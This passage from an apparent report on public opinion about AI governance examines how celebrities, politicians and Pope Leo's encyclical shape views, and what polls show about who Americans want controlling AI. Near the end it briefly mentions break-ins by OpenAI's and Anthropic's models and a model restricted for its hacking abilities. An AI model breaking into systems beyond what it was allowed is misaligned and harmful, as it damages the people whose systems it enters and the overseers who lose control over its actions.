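The timing of a change in American opinion suggests more strongly that the speaker matters. According to The Washington Times (2026), Democrats and Republicans rated AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had become far more negative and Republicans more positive. In between, Donald Trump had returned to office and promoted the industry. Democrats may have taken this as a cue, though they may also have disliked what the companies did or what Trump's policies allowed. The parties still seem to disagree less about AI than about most issues. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 65 points on AI regulation and at least 75 on immigration, inflation and the economy.

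Researchers can isolate a party's influence by randomly assigning the position that participants are told it holds. Ma and Miles (2025) did this with a hypothetical American free trade agreement, so nobody could already have an opinion on it. People were significantly less supportive when they read that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. A treaty on superintelligence would be almost as unfamiliar to most voters, so it might lose Republican support if Bernie Sanders became its best-known advocate. To reduce that risk, organisers of joint statements have good reason to seek Steve Bannon's signature as well.

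### Endorsements of Covid vaccines

The largest body of evidence on named speakers comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents between 2020 and 2022. Some respondents learned that a well-known person had endorsed a vaccine, some read official guidance or requirements, and others read facts about the virus and the vaccines. The table gives the main results as changes in the share of respondents who intended to get a dose for themselves or their children. For the two mask messages, it gives the change in the share who supported the recommended rule.

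| Date | Respondents | Message | Change in points | Did the parties react differently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | All adults | Trump endorses the vaccine | −9.2 | Yes, Democrats fell and strong Republicans rose |
| October 2020 | All adults | Anthony Fauci endorses it | +5.5 | No |
| April 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | President Biden endorses it | −9.7 | Not clearly |
| April 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | Barack Obama endorses it | −10.9 | Not clearly |
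| June 2021 | All adults | Health agency advises masks for the unvaccinated only | +6.0 | No |
| September 2021 | All adults | Health agency advises masks for everyone | +1.5 | No |
| September 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | Facts about a more contagious variant (two tests) | −1.0 and +1.6, neither clearly different from zero | No |
| October 2022 | Vaccinated adults without a booster | Facts about the winter surge and the booster | +8.3 | No |
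| October 2022 | Adults living with vaccinated children who had no booster | The same facts | +16.2 | No |

Respondents read a description of the vaccine, and some also read that a particular person had endorsed it, with no argument given. This makes the experiments a fairly pure test of elite cues, which mostly failed. The endorsers included pharmacies, people's own doctors, religious leaders, the basketball player LeBron James and the television presenter Jorge Ramos. Only the endorsement from Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, had the intended effect on people of every party, and only in October 2020. By the following April, it had no detectable effect on people who were still unvaccinated.

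The October 2020 result on Trump's vaccine endorsement looks the most relevant to AI. His endorsement raised intentions to vaccinate among strong Republicans but put off more people than it persuaded, even though two-thirds of the control group already wanted the vaccine. When respondents read that both Trump and Fauci had endorsed it, the average loss and the split between the parties disappeared. A campaigner might conclude that a divisive supporter does less damage alongside a neutral one. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, signed by both Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, is somewhat similar, but the vaccine result may not carry over to AI.

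The losses for Biden and Obama are more surprising, since even unvaccinated Democrats reacted badly to their endorsements. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that these Democrats may have had weak ties to their party, or may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. By April 2021, many Americans who trusted Biden on vaccines had presumably already been vaccinated, so the survey reached the people he was least likely to persuade.

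The same problem makes it hard to conclude that information works better than endorsement. Facts had their largest effects in 2022, among people who had already accepted one vaccine for themselves or their children. Giving facts to unvaccinated adults in 2021 had no measurable effect. About half of all tests of information and guidance showed no effect. There is stronger evidence that facts and guidance did not set the parties against each other, whether or not they worked.

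The identity of the source also mattered in the mask experiments, although the researchers classified these as guidance. They added only the words "Following CDC recommendations" to one of the answers, referring to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal health agency. Naming this authority moved Democrats and Republicans together, even though the researchers gave no reason for the recommendation. Probably no public body on AI is as familiar to Americans, which leaves popes, actors and company heads more room to influence opinion.

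### Celebrities people like and experts they don't know

If a name works by making people like a message more, a popular celebrity should be able to soften an opponent's opinion. Spitz, Abu-Akel and West (2021), in *Interventions for Softening Can Lead to Hardening of Opinions*, tested this with 379 Americans they recruited online. They first asked which celebrities each person liked and disliked, and what the person thought about climate change, vaccination, immigration and abortion. Each person later read one opinion on each topic. The researchers took the opinions from real news stories and attributed them to a speaker of their choice:

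- a celebrity whom the person liked, who disagreed with them;
- a celebrity whom the person disliked, who disagreed with them;
- an invented expert, Dr Michael Barnes, who disagreed with them;
- a celebrity whom the person disliked, who agreed with them.

On average, no speaker softened respondents' views. People's opinions became firmer after the expert disagreed with them and after a celebrity they disliked agreed with them. The researchers had expected agreement from a disliked celebrity to push people away from their opinion. Respondents also felt less empathy for speakers who had disagreed with them, including celebrities they had liked. An actor who speaks about AI could therefore lose some fans without persuading anyone who disagrees.

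The experiment attributed every opinion to a speaker, so it can't show whether people were resisting the celebrity or the opinion itself. The researchers also chose topics on which Americans were already deeply divided. Before reading anything, each respondent filled in a long questionnaire on every topic and wrote a short statement of their own opinion, which may have made them less willing to change it.

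In *Celebrity Opinion Influences Public Acceptance of Human Evolution* (2018), Steven Arnocky and colleagues told Canadian students that George Clooney or Emma Watson had recommended a book for or against evolution. Students accepted evolution more when the star had recommended the book in favour of it than when the same star had recommended the book against it. A biology professor's recommendation made no detectable difference.

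The results differ partly because the teams made different comparisons. Suppose a star's support raises acceptance of an idea by 3 points and the star's opposition lowers it by 3. Arnocky's comparison of support with opposition would show a 6-point effect. Baxter-King and colleagues' comparison with people who read no endorsement would show only a 3-point effect, and might miss it in a small sample.

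The speaker's identity probably matters less than how settled people's opinions already are. A student who has not thought much about evolution can easily adopt Emma Watson's view, while someone with firm views on abortion has reasons ready when a favourite singer disagrees. The 2008 Democratic primaries fit this pattern. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated in 2013 that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement brought Barack Obama about a million votes. Primary voters can't use party to choose between the candidates, so they have more use for another shortcut, such as an endorsement. The estimate relies on where Winfrey's magazine sold well rather than on random assignment, so it is less reliable than an experimental result.

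The effect also depends on what the audience already associates with the speaker. Students probably could infer little about which political side they were joining from Clooney's opinion on evolution, whereas voters in October 2020 could infer it from Trump's opinion on any subject. Experts also differ in how well the audience knows them. In 2020 Americans had watched Fauci for months, while Dr Barnes and the biology professor were strangers identified by their titles.

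On this account, a famous person could have some influence on public opinion about AI, because many people have no firm view of who should control it and the parties have not fully taken sides. But the same conditions allow politicians to turn AI into a party issue. After that, an actor or a pope who spoke about it would have much less influence.

### What Pope Francis's climate encyclical changed

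The closest precedent for *Magnifica Humanitas* is *Laudato Si'*, the encyclical in which Pope Francis called for action on climate change in June 2015. In *Cross-Pressuring Conservative Catholics?*, Nan Li and colleagues (2016) compared national surveys of Americans from just before and just after its release and found no general rise in concern about the climate. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned than those who hadn't, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned. Conservative Catholics who knew of it also considered the Pope less credible on the subject. Many seem to have resolved the conflict between their Church and their political allies by deciding that Francis was no authority on the climate.

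That interpretation is plausible, but nobody assigned people at random to hear about the encyclical. People who follow the news closely are more likely to have heard of it, and they tend to hold stronger partisan views. They might have been just as divided if Francis had written about something else.

Asheley Landrum and colleagues (2017), in *Processing the Papal Encyclical Through Perceptual Filters*, reduced this problem by surveying the same people before and after the release. Among those who had heard of the encyclical, Francis's credibility on climate change again depended on their political ideology. Catholics found him highly credible whether or not they had heard of it, while some non-Catholics who had heard of it found him more credible than those who had not. People who found him more credible were more likely to accept what he said about the climate. The encyclical may therefore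 have affected people mainly through their trust in the Pope on this subject, which it raised for some and lowered for others.

A randomised experiment by Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2017) had a more encouraging result. They showed some Americans a picture of Pope Francis before asking about climate change. Those who saw the picture, including Republicans, were somewhat more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. This doesn't mean they would support a carbon tax, but it is a change a pope might hope for, and it would be a natural outcome to measure in studies of Pope Leo.

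Leo has an easier subject than Francis did, since climate change had divided American parties for two decades by 2015. But opinions of Leo himself have become more partisan. In April 2026, a month before the encyclical on AI, a YouGov (2026) poll for the Economist put his net favourability (the share with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one) at +76 among Democrats and −13 among Republicans. He had just criticised the war in Iran. On the war, 85 percent of Democrats said they agreed more with Leo than with Trump and Vice President JD Vance, while 66 percent of Republicans agreed more with Trump and Vance.

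Some Catholics have also changed their minds about him. Pew Research Center's *More Catholic Democrats than Republicans View Pope Leo Favorably* (2026) reports that favourable views among Catholic Republicans fell from 84 percent in August 2025 to 72 percent around the start of June 2026, while unfavourable views rose from 6 to 22 percent. The later survey began the day after the encyclical came out, so the war is a likelier cause than anything he wrote about AI. But if Republicans now think of Pope Leo as a critic of Trump, attaching his name to a proposal about AI could reduce their support for it.

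### The poll on the Pope and AI

The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,604 US adult citizens between 29 May and 1 June, just after Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*. National Catholic Reporter (2026) made two claims about the results that need correcting: that Leo's net favourability was +37, the highest of the public figures it compared, and that most Americans agreed with him about AI.

The pollster's own results show that 55 percent view Leo favourably and 23 percent unfavourably, a net rating of +32. The newspaper's figures for Trump, Vance and Kamala Harris are also 5 to 7 points more favourable than the published results, so it may have used a different set of respondents. Leo leads Trump by 54 points in both sets of figures. Leo's net rating was also +32 in April, which suggests that the encyclical did little to change his popularity.

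The claim about agreement is more misleading. Sixty-one percent of respondents agreed that people can welcome AI as a way to relieve suffering and open up new possibilities, provided they keep what makes them human, which the statement defined as "our capacity for relationship and love". Twenty-two percent disagreed and 17 percent were not sure. According to YouGov (2026), the pollsters lightly edited this and four other statements and did not attribute any of them to a person, so respondents were not told that this one came from the pope.

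| Whose words | Claim | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI feels no joy or pain and doesn't know love from within | 83% | 7% |
| Sundar Pichai of Google | AI will open up new ways of doing things | 65% | 21% |
| Pope Leo XIV | People can embrace AI if they keep their humanity | 61% | 22% |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | AI will change jobs as earlier tools did | 54% | 30% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die | 22% | 50% |

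Slightly more respondents agreed with the statement by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, than with the Pope's conditional sentence. At least about 48 percent must have agreed with both Pichai's statement and the Pope's statement about joy and pain, which is possible because the statements don't conflict. None of them concerns who should control AI, and a Google executive could endorse the statement that 61 percent agreed with without changing any of the company's plans.

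People who liked Pope Leo and people who disliked him agreed with his statements about AI at similar rates. YouGov takes this as a sign that his ideas about AI are less divisive than the rest of his papacy. That seems right for these two statements when they appear without his name. The poll doesn't show whether Republicans would still have agreed if his name had been attached.

Even if the poll had named Leo, the 61 percent figure would not have measured his influence. Many respondents would have held the same opinion if he had never written about AI, and others might like him because he already agrees with them. Some people also tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding sentence a pollster reads out.

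An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to read the statement with Leo's name, the statement without a name, or nothing. All three groups would then answer the same question about who should decide which AI systems companies build. Comparing the two groups that read the statement would show the effect of the name, and comparing the group that read the unsigned statement with the group that read nothing would show the effect of the words alone.

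The experiment would need a large sample. The poll's margin of error is 3.5 points for all 1,604 people. If the pollsters had put Leo's name on the statement for half of them, the margin for the difference between the halves would have doubled to 7 points. (The estimate from each half has twice the variance of the full-sample estimate, and the two variances add.) An effect the size of Fauci's 5.5 points might then have been indistinguishable from chance, but four times as many people would probably be enough to detect it.

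Existing polls allow a comparison over time, though a much weaker one. On 9 to 11 May, two weeks before the encyclical, 71 percent of Americans told the same pollster that AI was advancing too fast. Just after it, 65 percent said so in response to a similar question. The change in wording could explain the drop, but there is no sign that the Pope made Americans more worried about the pace of AI.

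### Attention and persuasion

A famous speaker may draw attention to a question, such as whether governments should license the largest AI models, without persuading anyone to change their opinion on it. People who had ignored the question may start to think about it, or it may seem more important to them compared with other questions. Communication researchers call this power to direct attention agenda-setting. In experiments for *News That Matters* (1987), Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder edited television news programmes so that some viewers saw more stories about a particular problem, and those viewers came to rank it as more important.

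A famous speaker can draw wide attention to a subject without teaching people much about it. In May 2013, Angelina Jolie wrote that she had had a preventive double mastectomy because she carried a gene mutation that greatly raised her risk of cancer. Dina Borzekowski and colleagues soon surveyed 2,572 American adults and found that about three in four knew her story, but fewer than one in ten understood enough to compare her risk with that of a woman without the mutation. In another study, Sunita Desai and Anupam Jena found that genetic testing rose by nearly two-thirds in the three weeks after her article appeared, while the rate of mastectomies did not rise.

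Celebrities who talk about AI may have a similar effect. Someone who hears Joseph Gordon-Levitt talk about chatbots and children might look up the Utah bill, read the governor's objections and end up agreeing with the governor. The actor would still have brought one more person into the debate, which may be enough for a campaigner who trusts the strength of the argument. But a pollster who asked only about regulation would conclude that his appeal had failed or even backfired.

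Attention can also affect policy when opinion stays the same. Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before Leo published his encyclical. If he led some of them to care about this as much as they care about prices, politicians would have more reason to act, even if poll answers about the pace of AI stayed the same. Lenz found that voters often give little weight to positions they have picked up from politicians, which suggests that getting people to care more about the issue is at least as valuable as raising agreement by a few points.

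A public figure's fame can just as easily help the other side. Peter Thiel's insults drew attention to the encyclical among people who would never have read it, but those people heard about it as part of a quarrel over China and Communism. When people first hear about a subject through a political fight, they learn which side each speaker is on before they learn what the subject is. The Covid experiments suggest that they will then have trouble judging it on its merits.

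Survey experiments are badly suited to measuring whether a speaker draws attention to an issue, because every participant has to read the message. In October 2020, people also already knew about the pandemic, so an endorsement from Trump or Fauci could only persuade them or put them off. Far fewer people have thought about who should control AI, and the main effect of a pope or an actor speaking about it may be to get them to think about it. To test this, researchers would have to let people choose what to read, offer the same article about AI with or without a famous name in the headline, and count how many opened it before asking anyone's opinion.

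## Whom the public wants in control of AI

Most Americans want AI to stay under human control, and most would rather governments set the rules than companies. They are much less sure which part of government should do it, or whether any part would do it well. People in other countries often disagree, and poll results everywhere depend on which answers the pollster offers.

### Who Americans think should be in charge

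The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports on a September 2026 survey of American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave that importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for not slowing AI development. But people rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to say what they would give up for human control.

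People rarely bring up control unprompted. Pew Research Center asked respondents to explain in their own words why they thought AI was risky (*Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 2025). Of the 57 percent who rated its risks for society as high, 17 percent (about one in ten of all adults) gave people's ability to control it as their main reason. More worried that AI would erode human abilities and relationships (27 percent) or make information less accurate (18 percent). One man wrote that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", which could refer to technical control, political control or both. The AP-NORC question doesn't separate the two meanings either.

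Other pollsters have asked more directly who should control AI. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly ran the poll in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) is a university survey. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution on AI.

| Date | Commissioned by | Respondents | Who should be in charge |
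|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | The technology industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11%, no regulation about 10% |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adult citizens | The federal government should lead 52%, state governments 15%, not sure 33% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Government-led safety standards 62%, company-led standards 24%, not sure 14% |

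Americans seem to agree fairly well that public authorities should have more say than companies over AI, but not on which authority. Fox News concluded that voters had little agreement on who should regulate AI. The industry came first in its poll with 28 percent, but the states, Congress and the president together got 61 percent. The AI Policy Institute found almost the same division when it offered only governments and companies.

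Few respondents to the Fox News poll share Trump's view that the president should control AI; 11 percent chose that office. They might have answered differently if the question had named a president they liked. Many people also want to keep a role for the states. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI, while 50 percent would let them act until Congress passes a law and 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

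A question that makes people choose between governments and companies doesn't measure how many want both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults that YouGov conducted for the broadcaster from 16 to 18 September. Respondents thought companies and the government shared responsibility for managing AI. They tended to doubt that companies would act responsibly on their own, and more wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. This is consistent with the AI Policy Institute's result, since someone can want the government to set standards and still expect companies to do most of the daily work.

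None of these pollsters offered the public itself as an answer. The closest poll was conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry campaigned against him. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that voters of both parties thought the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The question uses Bernie Sanders's frame, and few people would side with the billionaires. It also doesn't specify how the public would decide, which could mean passing a law, holding a referendum or owning half the shares in OpenAI. The same 1,502 registered voters put AI last on a list of 13 issues they cared about.

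### Little trust in anyone

Many Americans who want the government to regulate AI doubt that it can. In early 2026, 63 percent of voters lacked faith that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. In a Pew survey summarised in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported similar doubts in May among Democrats and independents, while Republicans were divided.

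These results are compatible with the preference for government standards, even though people seem to doubt the government at least as much as the companies. A person can think elected officials have the right to decide and still expect them to decide badly. The wording of trust questions also matters. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (November 2026) asked Americans about the leaders of major AI companies "in general". Someone could rate those leaders poorly and still think they understand their own systems better than Congress does. That may be why more than a quarter of respondents to the Fox News poll chose the industry to oversee itself, although in a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 82 percent said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI.

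Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans on the issue, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Trump did worse, with 67 percent disapproving of his handling of AI. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters found a similar lack of trust in both parties, and 57 percent of those voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026).

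Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI. In the Annenberg survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate it. Even among the few respondents who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43 percent said so. The question measures dissatisfaction with the current rules but not which rules people want instead. Someone who wants chatbots to carry a warning label and someone who wants to close OpenAI would both answer "too little".

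### National, international and private rules in seven countries

The best international evidence on whom the public wants to write the rules is Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 experiment, in which people in seven countries chose between pairs of proposals. They first rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 to 7. The other columns show how many percentage points more often people chose a proposal with the first feature than one with the second. Figures in brackets could easily be due to chance.

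| Country | AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | 5.59 | (+1.3) | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | 4.77 | (+3.0) | (+1.6) | +5.4 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | (−3.0) | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
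| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 | (+0.4) |
| All seven | 5.28 | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

People in every country lean towards regulation, but they want different things from it. British participants put safety first. When the two proposals differed in purpose, they chose the safer one about 70 percent of the time, judging by the figures. Chinese participants had no clear preference between safety and innovation, but had the strongest preference for government rules. Americans preferred government rules to company rules only slightly, choosing the government proposal about 52 percent of the time when the proposals differed on this point. The AI Policy Institute's poll found a much larger gap, 62 to 24, partly because the institute asked only who should lead, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's participants also had to weigh the rules' purpose and reach.

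The differences between uses of AI were small. In the combined sample, the preference for governments over firms ranged from 0.6 points for the workplace to 4.6 for policing, and the preference for international rules ranged from 1.6 points for policing to 5.0 for warfare. So a call for a treaty on autonomous weapons has only somewhat more support than a call for a treaty on AI in general. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about superintelligence, which, if the warnings about it are right, is more like weapons than workplace software.

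The modest average preference for governments, 2.9 points, may be overstated. Participants answered three sets of questions in random order, and their preference for governments was about 4 points stronger in the second set they answered, and about 3 points stronger in the third, than in the first. The preference in the first set must therefore have been below 1 point. Perhaps many people had not thought about who should write the rules until they had seen the question a few times. The preference for safety did not depend on the order in this way, so it seems much more firmly held.

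The researchers' main conclusion is that the policies of major powers are out of step with what citizens want. They estimate that people would be most likely to choose safety rules that governments write and apply internationally (about 59 percent) and least likely to choose innovation rules that firms write and apply nationally (about 41 percent), a combination they liken to current American policy. But the difference between safety and innovation accounts for roughly two-thirds of that gap. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people want different goals from the ones the United States has adopted, but much weaker evidence that they want different people in control.

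Lundgren and Tallberg also compared participants who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with those who had none of these. The privileged group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for governments was 8.6 points stronger. Most people who write about AI governance belong to that group. If they share its preferences, public debate will focus more on who writes the rules, and less on safety, than most citizens would.

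About 39 percent of online participants failed an attention check, but excluding them hardly changed the results. In India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, the survey company reached few people with little education, so it counted some of those it did reach as 16 or 17 people each. Without this weighting, the preference for safety in India and China is statistically significant, but the samples are less representative of the population.

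Confidence in a government doesn't always go with wanting it to set the rules. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a survey by the consulting firm KPMG in which 71 percent of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 86 percent in China, 70 percent in India and 60 percent in Singapore, but only 49 percent in the United States, 47 percent in Japan and 45 percent in the United Kingdom. Yet in the 2025 experiment the British clearly preferred governments to firms, and Indians did not. One reason may be that people in India and South Africa trusted technology companies much more than government. People in China may also be reluctant to tell a pollster they doubt their government, which would inflate both China's KPMG figure and the preference for government rules.

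### How the options change the result

A forced-choice question makes people pick between the options offered, with no middle answer. Questions about the pace of AI show how much the answers on offer can matter. AP-NORC let people say that development was too fast, about right or too slow; 64 percent said too fast and 27 percent were happy with the pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also allowed "not sure". In that February survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent were happy with the pace and 16 percent were unsure.

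Pollsters get larger majorities when they don't offer a middle answer. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23 percent preferred speed even with mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development that manages the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development. Someone who thinks the current pace is about right could easily choose the careful option in either poll, since hardly anyone wants companies to be careless. These polls therefore don't show that 8 in 10 Americans want AI to slow down.

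Support for a ban varies far more. The table's source for the poll by the communications firm Bryson Gillette is *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), and its source for the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll is Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*

| Commissioned by | Date and respondents | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% |
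| Future of Life Institute | Autumn 2025, about 2,000 adults | Superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | September 2023, 1,118 Americans | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, same voters | A ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe, instead of no regulation | 63% |
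| Bryson Gillette | Late September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Opposition to companies building superintelligence | 58% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, same voters | The same temporary ban, instead of mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| CBS News | September 2026, 2,051 adults | Stopping AI completely | Very few |

The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters on the same day about two similar policies, and 82 percent agreed with one while 21 percent chose the other. Both would make companies wait for proof of safety or control. One applies to systems more powerful than today's and the other to systems smarter than humans, but that small difference can't explain a gap of 61 points. The question that got 82 percent agreement offered no alternative and mentioned no drawback. The other question included an alternative that sounded nearly as safe and less drastic.

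The institute described that alternative, mandatory standards, as including guardrails to prevent people from using AI to make bioweapons and to prevent AI from evading human control. Someone who wanted a ban because AI might escape human control had little reason left to choose one. But if nobody yet knows how to build a guardrail that keeps a superintelligence under human control, a law requiring one would also stop companies from building superintelligence. Some of the 66 percent who chose standards over a ban may therefore have supported something close to a ban without knowing it, while others may have wanted only a safety inspection, and the poll results don't show how many people were in each group.

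The two organisations with a strong interest in the answer published polls that suit their positions. The AI Policy Institute, which supports cautious deployment, stressed that voters prefer safeguards to a ban. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, stressed that most people want superhuman AI to wait or never exist. Both results could be right. CBS News, which had no comparable stake, found that very few people want to stop AI completely. That is compatible with both results, because "AI" includes medical software and chatbots as well as superintelligence. CBS respondents also expected medical breakthroughs and thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Without misquoting a poll, a politician who proposed to ban superintelligence could cite 64 percent support, and an opponent could reply that hardly anyone wants to stop AI.

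Answers to questions about the parties also depend on whether people can decline to pick one. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51 percent said the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans. When AP-NORC allowed people to say "neither" or "both equally", more than half did. The Fox News question is useful for predicting how people might vote when they have only two candidates, but it makes the public look much more partisan about AI than it is.

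Mentioning a cost can also sharply reduce support. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent of people would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. Few pollsters ask whether people would still support controlling AI if doing so had drawbacks. Many of the 8 in 10 Americans who think human control is highly important might not accept a slower cure for cancer or a weaker position against China in return.

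The order of the answers can also affect the results. Lundgren and Tallberg's participants chose the first proposal 56 percent of the time, although its position was unrelated to its content. This effect cancels out in their experiment because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. In its August 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) varied the order of the first two answers when it asked how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel. A pollster who always put "concerned" before "excited" might find slightly more concern than exists.

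The results also depend on the type of answer people give. Lundgren and Tallberg also had people rate each proposal from 1 to 7. The most popular combination of features scores about 4.8 and the least popular about 4.5. By this measure, people would mildly support almost any regulation of AI, including rules that technology firms write for themselves. The ratings show that many people who prefer one proposal in a forced choice would hardly mind getting the other.

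### Whether opinion has moved

Some polls show no large change in opinion between 2025 and 2026, although public figures talked about AI far more in 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026, 62 percent of voters said AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same as in August 2025. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports that 67 percent of the more than 4,400 adults in the earlier poll also believed AI would have consequences beyond human control. Between the two polls, the Statement on Superintelligence was published, Pope Leo issued his encyclical, Jacob Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump claimed the danger was a hoax.

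Other poll series have changed little over longer periods. Fox News polls have found similar levels of doubt about the federal government's ability to regulate AI since 2023. In AI Policy Institute polls, 62 percent of voters said they were more concerned than excited about AI in July 2023, and 56 percent said so in June 2026. The share who were more excited went from 21 to 18 percent. The institute used a different survey company for the second poll, so the small fall in concern may not be real, but the figures don't suggest that concern has risen sharply.

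Fox News reports that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. Among voters under 30, the increase was 13 points. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that more Americans were using AI than in 2025, and that a larger share thought it did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. Opinion did not become more positive overall as use grew, although frequent users are less negative than people who never use AI.

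The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers the most informative comparison, because 1,241 people answered both of its surveys. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent, and the share who expected AI to harm the country fell from 42 to 39 percent, but both of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

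In about four months, many people turned against the data centres that run AI without becoming more pessimistic about AI itself. Plausible reasons are electricity bills, noise and water use, which people heard more about through local campaigns before the midterm elections. Opposition rose by 15 points among Republicans, from 39 to 54 percent, and by 12 points among Democrats, from 57 to 69 percent. Some people may have followed Sanders, who had called for a halt to new data centres, but if his influence were the main cause, opposition should have risen mostly among Democrats. Republicans turned against data centres while President Trump was promoting the industry, which suggests that what they saw or heard locally mattered more to them than his support for it.

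That is only a hint, however, because too much else changed over the same months. Anthropic restricted a model in April because of its hacking abilities. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 65 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Pope Leo's encyclical also came out between the two Annenberg surveys. A rise in worry over that period could be due to the encyclical, AI's hacking abilities, layoffs, electricity prices or several of these together, and comparing two national totals can't show how much each contributed.

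A steady total is just as hard to interpret. Amodei's and Coxon's warnings may have worried some voters in September while Trump's dismissal of them reassured just as many others. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should also have made people more worried, so a steady total may mean that something else was reassuring them. Or most people whom such news could worry may have been worried already.

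Surveys can also miss small effects. Annenberg estimates that the share of people saying there is "too little" regulation rose by 2.5 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 7. The encyclical and other events that spring could have raised support for regulation by 5 points without the two surveys detecting it. The rise in opposition to data centres was large enough to detect, with an interval from about 7 to 17 points.

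Researchers could learn more by asking the same panel which speakers they had heard and comparing how much the listeners' opinions changed. This comparison would have the same weakness as the studies of Pope Francis's climate encyclical, because people who follow a pope or a senator differ from people who don't. Annenberg sends out each of its surveys in two halves, a few weeks apart. If a major speech fell between the halves, researchers could compare answers from before and after it, with much less time for layoffs, hacking incidents and electricity bills to affect the results. However, each half has only about 650 people and a margin of error of about 5 points.

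## What people understand about how AI is governed

Pollsters who ask who should control AI rarely check whether respondents know who controls it now. When researchers do test people's knowledge of AI, they usually ask how the technology works. Nearly everyone has heard of AI, but far fewer people have heard of any law on it.

### Which rules people have heard of

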